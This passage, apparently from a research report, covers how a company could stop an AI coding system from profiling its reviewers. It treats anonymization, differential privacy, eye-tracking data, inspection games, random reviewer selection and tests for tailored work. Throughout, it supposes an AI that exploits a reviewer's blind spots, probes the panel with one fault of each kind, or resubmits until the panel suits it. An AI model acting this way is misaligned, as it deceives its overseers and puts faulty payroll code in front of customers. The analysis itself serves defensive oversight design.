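| Participants | 27.6% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
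| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, using vaguer terms | 12.0% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found personal information. It is also meant to remove explicit details rather than indirect clues.

A rewrite hides a personal detail only if it changes the words that reveal it. One participant changed "MBA" to "my degree", which hid the writer's education. Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", so the writer's education could still be inferred. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked in only 37% of the rewrites that used it. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates can be used to compare strategies but not to estimate how often they work overall.

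Another problem for Ruth is that she never comments on the tax library. This is the main clue that she trusts it, and rewriting her comments can't hide it.

### Anonymization by language models

Language models are better at hiding personal attributes in text when one model guesses the attributes, another removes whatever made the guesses possible, and the two repeat this several times. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained one small model to do both jobs on the user's own device, so that private text doesn't have to go to an AI company. A larger model, GLM-5, then tried to infer eight attributes from the rewritten comments and scored how much of the original meaning they kept, from 0 to 1.

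| Version of the text | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept | Attributes inferred, harder texts | Meaning kept, harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Explicit identifiers masked | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

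Masking names and similar details barely helped. GRASP helped much more, but a review comment that had lost half its meaning would be of little use to the system fixing the code. The study also did not test any opinions, such as political views.

Such tools can fail if training penalizes only an attacker's correct guesses about the writer. When the researchers tried this, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker it trained against, and a stronger attacker could still use them. GRASP instead loses reward for any confident guess the attacker makes, even a wrong one.

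Hiding someone's identity is a different task. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) uses 53 real interviews that an AI agent had already traced to specific people by searching the web. After software masked the explicit identifiers, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the interviewees, depending on the model. After an earlier method of rewriting with a language model, they identified 10 to 12. The paper's own method, AURA, searches for details that could identify the interviewee, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. With AURA, agents identified 0 to 7 interviewees, and the text kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 66% for the earlier method.

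AURA is designed to preserve interviewees' reasoning and beliefs, because people who study interviews need them. But Ruth needs to hide her beliefs from the company, which already knows who she is.

Anonymity can also fail when an attacker has a person's earlier writing. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous chatbot conversations to earlier ones by known users. For software developers using coding agents, the attack correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 known users, while wrongly claiming a match for 10% of people who weren't in the records. For users of a general chatbot, it succeeded with at most about 10%. Rewriting the prompts made almost no difference. Guided rewriting was more effective in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, where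 it cut an attacker's score for identifying authors from 0.827 to 0.561, while simple paraphrasing cut it only to 0.762.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to the result of an analysis to limit what anyone can learn from it about one person. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2019) explains that this limit holds even against an attacker who already has everyone else's data.

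Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the noisy analysis. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a data set includes Ruth's record, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing a result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The maximum probability is 95% at ε = 3 and 99.99997% at ε = 15.

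The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person can change the result. Suppose the payroll company publishes the average share of configuration files that its reviewers open. With three reviewers, one person changing from 0% to 100% moves the average by 33 points. At ε = 1, the standard method would add noise averaging 33 points in size, which would make the figure useless. With 1,000 reviewers, the noise would average only 0.1 points. The ε values of repeated reports also add up, so ten reports at ε = 1 together guarantee only ε = 10.

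Even with a small ε, differential privacy limits only what one person's data add. If a noisy summary of 1,000 reviewers shows that most of them skip rounding, an AI system can reasonably expect Ruth to skip it too.

The noise can also make text unusable. Li and colleagues tested a method that applies differential privacy to each word of an interview. With a parameter of 10 per word, the agents identified nobody, but the text kept none of its useful information. With a parameter of 140, the text kept about 59% of that information, and the agents identified 4 to 10 of the 53 people.

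### Noise in gaze data

Differential privacy seems well suited to gaze recordings because people can't easily control their eyes. In *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019) had 20 people read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in virtual reality. They added noise to the gaze data to hide the readers' gender while still letting software recognize the type of document. At ε = 15, gender predictions fell almost to the chance level of 54%, while software still recognized the document about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The noise worked against the gender-prediction program they tested, but ε = 15 provides almost no formal guarantee of privacy, and a better program might recover more.

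Adding independent noise to each gaze measurement also protects people poorly, because a person's gaze changes little from one moment to the next. If someone looks at one spot for a quarter of a second, a tracker that takes 1,000 measurements a second records 250 nearly identical positions. Averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of about 16.

To deal with such correlations, Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues transformed the recordings before adding noise (*Differential Privacy for Eye Tracking with Temporal Correlations*, 2020). With data from the same 20 readers, they could still recognize the document type 87% of the time at ε = 0.48. But accuracy was only slightly higher, 88%, with a hundredth of the noise. They had also tuned the method separately for each document type, which may itself have left signs of the type in the data, so the 87% may overstate how useful such private recordings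 would be.

*PrivateGaze* (2024) reports a more typical trade-off for software that estimates gaze from camera images. Differential privacy with parameters between 0.1 and 1 protected people's identities well but made the gaze estimates much less useful.

Methods without a formal privacy guarantee can keep more of the data's usefulness. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) uses a neural network to compress each gaze recording, add noise to the compressed version and reconstruct a plausible recording from it. A program identified 81.9% of 105 people from the original recordings but 10.5% from the altered ones, even after training on altered data. Guessing would identify about 1%. Software could still predict from the altered recordings where people would look next.

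*Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) applies encrypted computation to comparing eye movements. This technique can keep the recordings secret without distorting them, but it does not limit what the result of the comparison reveals.

The dangerous information in the payroll company's recordings is which lines Ruth skips. Hiding whose eyes a recording shows would achieve nothing, because the company knows who sits at each screen. Aziz and Komogortsev's method shifts gaze positions by about one degree, or roughly a centimeter on a screen 60 centimeters away, so a large skipped block would still be visible. Since apps can also infer gaze without access to the tracker, the company would do better not to install eye trackers.

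### Keeping records away from the system

The company could avoid most of these trade-offs by denying the AI system access to reviewers' records. To fix a change, the system needs a description of the problem, but not the reviewer's name, past verdicts or log of opened files. A person or a separate program could turn the reviewers' comments into a list of required fixes and give the system only that list.

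The company would also have to block less obvious ways for the system to learn about its reviewers. If Ruth uses the same system for her own code, it must not have access to its memory of those conversations when it writes changes for her to review. The company shouldn't train the system on reviewers' verdicts either, because that would teach it their weaknesses anyway.

Separation can make explanations less useful, because a system without information about Ruth can't tailor them to her by using accounting terms or skipping what she already knows. Reviewers could instead set such preferences themselves, or a separate tool that isn't rewarded for approval could adapt the explanations. A dashboard that shows the system's estimates of its users might reveal unwanted profiling, but only if those estimates are accurate. Developers who want to use models of evaluators' beliefs to correct feedback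 would still need detailed records, and they should prevent the system under review from accessing both the records and the models.

The loss seems acceptable for code review. A good explanation mostly covers what changed, why, and how the system tested it, and every reviewer needs that information.

Even complete separation leaves one leak, because the system has to learn whether the company accepted its changes. If the panel always misses the same kinds of fault, a system that can identify the faults it submitted can find out which kinds the panel misses by submitting one fault of each of the ten kinds. Hiding the individual votes would not help, because the system needs to predict the panel's decision. The company can address this leak only by making the reviews less predictable.

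### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who can't check everything and a party that decides whether to break the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. If the auditor selects controls at random for each audit, the chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6%, over three. If the auditor always inspected the same 8, a company that knew this could put all its faults in the other 12.

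The theory also shows how often to inspect. Suppose a faulty change gains the AI system 1 point if nobody inspects it and costs it 4 points if somebody does. With an inspection rate of p, the system gains nothing on average from submitting a fault when:

(1 − p) × 1 = p × 4

This gives p = 20%. For the company, an inspection takes one hour and catching a fault saves 20 hours, so inspecting breaks even when 5% of changes are faulty. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior.

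If the company raises the penalty from 4 points to 9, the inspection rate at this balance falls to 10%, but the fault rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the company's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model of AI oversight. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but deterred offenders more than it predicts.

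The paradox disappears if the company commits to an inspection rate in advance instead of inspecting only when it expects to benefit. At a fixed rate of 25%, the system would lose an average of 0.25 points per fault (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4). Shorter inspections would also help, since half-hour inspections would be worthwhile once 2.5% of changes were faulty. These results assume that the system weighs gains against losses, which a trained model may not do.

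Random inspection doesn't require secret rules. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) includes a model in which the attacker knows the odds of every possible defense but not which one the defender has drawn. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies players who can simulate an opponent's strategy but can't predict its random choices. Even a perfect digital twin of Ruth couldn't predict whether a lottery would select her. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits of AI agents so that they can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

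### Drawing reviewers after the work is fixed

The most direct use of this idea is to choose reviewers at random after the AI system has submitted a change and can no longer alter it. The system can still choose a fault that many reviewers miss, but it can't tailor the fault to the people who will check it.

Suppose the company can draw on a large pool of reviewers, and 30% of them miss the worst kind of fault. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers miss it is:

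3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6%

The system succeeded about 79% of the time against a fixed panel when it had perfect information about the panel's blind spots. The benefit of a random draw depends on how common the worst blind spot is.

| Share of the pool that misses the chosen fault | Gets past a majority of three | Gets past all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
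| 40% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

If 70% of the pool shares a blind spot, a random draw protects the company hardly better than the fixed panel. And ordinary training can teach models to exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share. Outside reviewers may also know less about payroll. If bringing them in raises the share of reviewers who miss the fault from 30% to 40%, the chance that the fault gets through rises from 21.6% to 35.2%.

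The draw must also be final. If the system could withdraw and resubmit a change whenever the panel was unsuitable, it would have a 91% chance of getting a suitable one within ten draws (1 − 0.784¹⁰).

A company with only three reviewers can't hide who will review a change, but it can randomize what they look for. After each submission, a program could randomly assign each reviewer two of ten kinds of fault to check closely, with no overlap. If a close check finds 80% of faults and one reviewer's discovery is enough to stop a change, these checks alone would catch a fault of any given kind 48% of the time (0.8 × 6/10). Even a reviewer who trusted the tax library would sometimes have to check rounding. The scheme would add six checks per change.

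### Testing for tailored work

The company also needs to know whether its AI system adapts its work to individual reviewers. It could test this by giving the system the same task with different reviewer profiles:

1. Choose tasks for which hidden tests can detect each kind of fault.
2. Run each task many times with Ruth's records, with Imran's, with an invented reviewer's and with none.
3. Count the faults of each kind in the code.
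4. Compare the explanations, rating their tone separately from the facts they include.

A change in tone is usually harmless, because Ruth can still judge the code if the system writes to her more formally. Leaving out a fact is more serious, though it may be justified, for example if she already knows it. But the number of faults in the code should not depend on who will review it.

The most convincing sign of a problem would be more rounding faults in work for Ruth and more configuration faults in work for Imran. If Ruth's profile led to more faults of every kind, its length might simply have distracted the system. The company would need about 430 runs per profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rounding faults from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

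Wen and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues, and Williams and Carroll came closest to running this test, but none of them gave a model a real evaluator's own records. Someone else may have run the complete test.

Passing the test would not prove that the system is safe. The system might recognize the test and behave better than usual, so the company should use realistic profiles and run some comparisons during ordinary work. The test would also miss faults that exploit a weakness all the reviewers share, because the system would produce them whichever profile it had.

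### Secrecy and accountability

Hiding reviewers' records from an AI system may also hide them from people with good reason to examine them. If the company kept its reviewers' verdicts secret, customers could not find out that Ruth regularly approves rounding faults. Secrecy can also protect careless or biased overseers, which was the critics' main objection to France's ban on profiling judges.

The company can reduce this conflict by publishing the rules and odds of the lottery in advance and revealing the outcome only once the verdict is final. An independent auditor could examine individual records without passing them to the developers or the system. The company could also publish how often its reviewers miss each kind of fault, which would let customers judge the process as a whole.

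Each of these disclosures can help an attacker. Reviewers' names attached to past verdicts make it easier to build profiles for future reviews, and even pooled error rates reveal which fault is most likely to get through. Publishing the rates makes sense only if the company acts on them, for example by adding an automatic test for rounding before it releases them.

How much to disclose about overseers should also depend on their power. Judges exercise public authority over people who can't choose another court, so there is a strong case for publishing their names and the reasons for their decisions, even though this makes them easier to predict. A payroll company's customers mainly need to know whether the payslips are right, and an auditor can check that without publishing which errors Ruth tends to miss.
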